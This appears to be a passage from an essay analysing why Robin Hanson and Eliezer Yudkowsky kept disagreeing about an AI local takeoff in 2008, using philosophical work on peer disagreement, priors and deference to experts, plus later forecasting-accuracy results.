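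Probability theory partly explains why the skeptics' estimates didn't move. Someone who gives a claim a 0.1% probability and reasons consistently can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. The same limit applies to moving from 1% to 10%, so Hanson's failure to move isn't proof of stubbornness. Yudkowsky can't use this defence, because someone at 10% can consistently think they will probably drop to 1%.

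### Hidden evidence and special priors

Yudkowsky's own explanation is that the real reasons for a belief are often hard to put into words. This accounts for the posts' failure to persuade better than it accounts for the gap between his estimates and Hanson's.

In an Econlib post three months before the debate, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to get at such reasons. When he disagrees with someone better informed, he asks what he would conclude if he had read everything that person has. He reckoned that nine times out of ten, a friend would admit that Caplan would still disagree. The tenth time, the friend would insist that Caplan would change his mind, and if Caplan trusted the friend, he could do so without seeing the evidence.

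Suppose Hanson had asked Yudkowsky, "Would I agree with you if I had seen all your evidence?" If Yudkowsky had said yes, they disagreed because Hanson hadn't seen some of that evidence. Hanson would then have had to decide whether to take Yudkowsky's word for it, since unshared evidence can sustain a disagreement only if someone distrusts the person who has it. If Yudkowsky had said no, they disagreed because their priors or their judgment differed.

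Different priors would produce a lasting disagreement even if neither man distrusted the other. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors "problematic" when applying Aumann's theorem to practical disputes. But Hanson could hardly defend his position this way, because he had written a test under which someone can keep an unusual prior only if he believes that whatever gave it to him was specially connected to the truth.

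Hanson's training in economics and Yudkowsky's years of thinking about programs that rewrite themselves count here as information, which the other man could take into account, rather than as priors. The remaining difference in priors would be something like temperament, perhaps a taste for dry accounts of slow accumulation or for stories with a turning point.

Suppose a fair coin toss before birth gave a man either a bold temperament, which leads him to put the chance of a local takeoff at 10%, or a cautious one, which leads him to put it at 1%. Once he knows about the toss, he can stand by both figures only if he thinks the chance of his being made bold was 10 in 11 in a world heading for a local takeoff and 10 in 21 in any other world. But the future of AI had no influence on the coin, so he can't consistently stand by both.

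Either man could reply that his leaning has a good track record. Hanson could argue that people who forecast from long trends usually beat people who forecast from theories. Yudkowsky could argue that people who understand a mechanism are the ones who see when a trend is about to break. These might be good arguments, but anyone can examine track records, so the disagreement would then be about evidence or who judges better, rather than about priors. Caplan, who expected his method to disturb Hanson, instead declared his own prior special ("laugh if you must!"), which anyone could do.

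The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, makes a similar point without using pre-priors. Two doctors have examined the same patient and read the same research. One is 65% confident in theory A because it is simpler, and the other is 65% confident in theory B because it fits the data slightly better. Both ways of weighing the evidence seem reasonable, so each doctor might keep their own view. But suppose the treatment for A is excruciating. The first doctor can't reasonably say that his colleague's opinion has just as much support as his own and then order the painful treatment because A is the theory he favors. He has no reason to think he is right this time unless he thinks his way of weighing evidence is generally more accurate than hers, which amounts to claiming that he is the better judge.

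Hanson and Yudkowsky may well have had different priors, and nothing in their exchanges rules this out. But to defend his prior, either man would have had to make the first doctor's claim.

### Can you judge your opponent by his arguments?

Distrust fits what happened better than any other single cause. Yudkowsky said he didn't trust Hanson enough to stay in a room with him until they agreed, and he later described deferring to Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom but not to Hanson. Each man also traced the other's opinion to a weakness: Yudkowsky blamed an economist's habits, and Hanson blamed the appeal of genius. We wouldn't expect that if they differed only in their priors. Even slight distrust would have been enough to produce the whole gap between their opinions.

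It is harder to say whether the distrust was reasonable. Under Christensen's demanding rule for such cases, you must explain the disagreement without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. If your being wrong then seems as good an explanation as the other person's being wrong, you should move towards their view. If you have excellent reason to think you are equals, you should come close to splitting the difference.

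In his main example, five friends divide a restaurant bill. One calculates in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Over many dinners, the two have been right equally often when they disagreed, and neither is drunk or tired tonight. The first friend can't conclude that she made a mistake just because he got $43, since she could use her own answer to conclude the same about him. He should now think the two answers are about equally likely.

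Explaining the disagreement by saying "his arguments are clearly flawed" usually has the same defect. Hanson thought there wasn't much in Yudkowsky's core argument, and Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models left out what mattered about AI, but each was judging the other's arguments by his own view of the question they disagreed about.

The phrase can sometimes pass the test. If the second friend had said that each person owed $450, more than the entire bill, the first could safely ignore her. Christensen argues that the kind of reasoning he is using entitles him to do so. Checking a share against the total goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't done it. The customer who argued with Verizon about dollars and cents was in the first friend's position, so Yudkowsky's favourite example from 2006 is compatible with Christensen's rule.

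Finding an answer obvious is not enough to justify keeping it when an equally reliable person disagrees. Christensen imagines two people who can "just see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are almost always right. If they reach opposite answers, both should lose confidence, even though each still finds their own answer obvious. Forecasts of machine intelligence in 2008 were far less reliable than checking a share of a restaurant bill against the total.

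Each man had some grounds for distrusting the other that didn't depend on the argument about AI. Christensen gives the example of a mother who can't understand why her son isn't first violin. We discount her opinion because we know parents are biased about their children. Hanson could say something similar about Yudkowsky, whose institute raised money to prevent or shape the event he predicted. Yudkowsky could answer that he had worked on the question for years, while Hanson had left AI research long before, and that economists like to think economics is the right tool. These grounds are real, but both men had them, and none looks strong enough to justify giving the other's opinion almost no weight. Christensen adds that disagreement should lower your confidence even when the other person is a slightly worse judge.

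The rule is easier to apply before the dispute begins. Christensen describes two weather forecasters with equal records who are about to study the same data. If they are asked beforehand who will have made the mistake if one arrives at 55% and the other at 45%, each should say that both are equally likely to have made it. Once they disagree, each will have convincing reasons in mind, but both knew in advance that they would. Yudkowsky gave something close to an advance answer in 2001, when he rated himself as less self-deceptive than Hanson. If that rating was sound, he had an independent reason to hold out seven years later, but he couldn't prove that it was.

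### The case for standing firm

Some philosophers reject Christensen's rule. In the passages that Christensen quotes, Richard Foley holds that a stranger who contradicts you becomes unreliable in your view, so you need a special reason to change your mind. Thomas Kelly holds that what you may believe depends on what the evidence supports, so if you have judged the evidence correctly and your opponent hasn't, his disagreement alone gives you no reason to change your mind.

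Kelly supports this with two imaginary worlds that have the same arguments about a philosophical puzzle. In one world the experts are divided, and in the other they all happen to favour one side. He thinks it would be odd for a student in the divided world to be less confident than a student in the other, who has the same arguments and could easily imagine experts who disagree.

Christensen replies that everyone already knows they might have made a mistake, but a real disagreement, unlike an imagined one, makes it more probable that somebody has. He also extends the restaurant story. Suppose seventeen people at the table, all brilliant at mental arithmetic, say $45. The man who got $43 could still say that only the sum matters and that he may have done it correctly, but he would be grossly irrational to stay as confident as before, even if $43 turned out to be right.

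This reply is convincing for restaurant bills, but less convincing when a dispute extends to how to reason. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether to forecast from past growth or from the workings of a mind, which experts were relevant, and how far to trust a long chain of argument. If each had set aside everything they disagreed about, he would have had little left to judge the other by. A defender of standing firm can fairly say that the rule then gives no clear answer. But that doesn't mean each should have relied on his own answer, because with so little to go on, neither had much basis for thinking himself the better judge.

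### Deferring to everyone else

In 2017 the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis defended a stronger kind of modesty. He argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one other person who judges the subject equally well, so your belief should depend almost entirely on the balance of opinion among people who judge it at least as well as you do.

Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice looking at a tree. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam is 80% sure that it's an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knew just this would say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would make smaller errors that way than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows, so they should say 60% too. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because his reasons still seem good to him, he counts them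 twice, since they already went into his 80%.

Lewis's practical advice is to find the people best qualified to answer, believe them if they agree, and hold no confident opinion if they don't. If Hanson and Yudkowsky had followed it, they would have treated their own opinions as two among many. Rather than compromise with each other, each would have adopted the experts' figure, and they would have agreed only as a side effect.

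That figure is less clear. If Hanson was right about what most AI researchers and growth economists thought, both men should have settled on a low probability, perhaps below his own 1%. But he had no survey to show it, and few of those people had studied the question. For subjects without real experts, Lewis suggests imagining that a crowd of people at least as reasonable as you studied the question, and asking whether you would expect them to agree with you. This exercise is useful, but your answer depends on the same judgment whose reliability is in doubt.

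Yudkowsky thinks everyone ends up using their own judgment somewhere. He once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no," and Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say "just no" to an interpretation of quantum mechanics. Lewis is more consistent, and puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He also concedes that a good deal of your own opinion can still enter through how you choose and weigh the experts. Few philosophers accept modesty as strong as his, so it seems a modest person should reject it. Lewis responds by exempting the rule from itself, which he admits is inelegant.

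Yudkowsky also denies that a way of thinking is bad because a crackpot could abuse it. He points out that programmers have never found a language in which it is hard to write bad code, and he expects no better of rules for reasoning. He is right about that, but Lewis is also right to ask people who dismiss the experts how they are better. Finding a fault in the experts isn't enough if you share it. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted the specialists on growth because all their experience was of human beings, but neither he nor anyone else had experience of a machine that redesigned itself.

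The drawback of modesty is that nobody discovers anything if everyone defers. Lewis recommends that people keep two estimates, one for how things look to them and one for what they believe after allowing for everyone else's opinion. They can argue from the first and bet on the second. Hal Finney had written on Overcoming Bias in 2008 about what to call the two, so the distinction was available to Hanson and Yudkowsky.

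So some of the disagreement may have been only apparent. If Hanson's 1% was his impression of how things looked, his considered belief could have been 3%, and the agreement norm applies only to considered beliefs. Neither man said whether he was reporting an impression or a considered belief. Yudkowsky's remark that he couldn't make himself believe in Hanson's future sounds like an impression, but he went on to act on his view, which suggests that it was also his considered belief.

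### The procedure they never tried

The agreement theorems describe people who tell each other their estimates, but the hundreds of pages of argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged contain only one figure that either man gave as his own estimate.

Because Hanson and Yudkowsky never exchanged estimates, neither saw how the other would adjust in response to his own, which might have given him reason to trust the other more. The best account of their failure to agree is that each discounted the other's judgment, largely on grounds that came from the dispute itself, and that they then relied on arguments, which couldn't remove this distrust. Vague claims made the disagreement look larger than it was, and reasons that were hard to state made it harder to resolve.

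Exchanging estimates might not have brought Hanson and Yudkowsky to agreement either. If they had tried it and only repeated 1% and 10% to each other, they would at least have learned that more information about the other's opinion wasn't going to help. We can't tell from their actual debate whether it would have. Lasting differences in their priors would produce the same gap between the estimates as lasting distrust of each other, and only the way the two men talked about each other favours distrust as the explanation.

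One blog debate can show that people may know the agreement theorems, endorse the rule against agreeing to disagree, argue in earnest for a month and still disagree, but not how often this happens. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated local takeoff because they disagreed about it, and nobody counts the questions on which they came to agree without a public debate.

### Would being right have been an excuse?

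If one company's AI outgrew the rest of the world next year, many people would conclude that Yudkowsky was right not to change his view in 2008.

Christensen thinks that people who reason correctly must still take account of evidence that they may have erred. He imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she was earlier given a drug that makes 99% of people bungle such calculations. She must have the dose checked before she hands over the prescription, even if she later turns out to be among the 1% who still calculate correctly. He takes the same view of two weather forecasters who ignore each other's conclusions when only one of them has read the data correctly. Both are wrong to ignore the other, including the one who read the data correctly.

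Kelly's view is more favorable to the person who was right, but the outcome alone wouldn't excuse Yudkowsky. He would also need to have read the evidence available in 2008 correctly, because an event that deserves a probability of 3% will sometimes happen. His later account makes this harder to claim, since he accepted that AI had first advanced for a different reason from the one he had given Hanson.

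Hanson couldn't claim much if no takeoff happened, because someone who gives a takeoff a 10% chance also expects it not to happen. Under the scoring rule that Yudkowsky used in 2006, Hanson's 1% estimate would score only about 0.1 better than a 10% estimate if there were no takeoff, but 2.3 worse if there were one.

Later results can still help people decide whom to trust next time, though less than one might hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

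Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which somewhat supports combining opinions before anyone knows the answer. Most of the questions from the 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants won't have answers until 2030.
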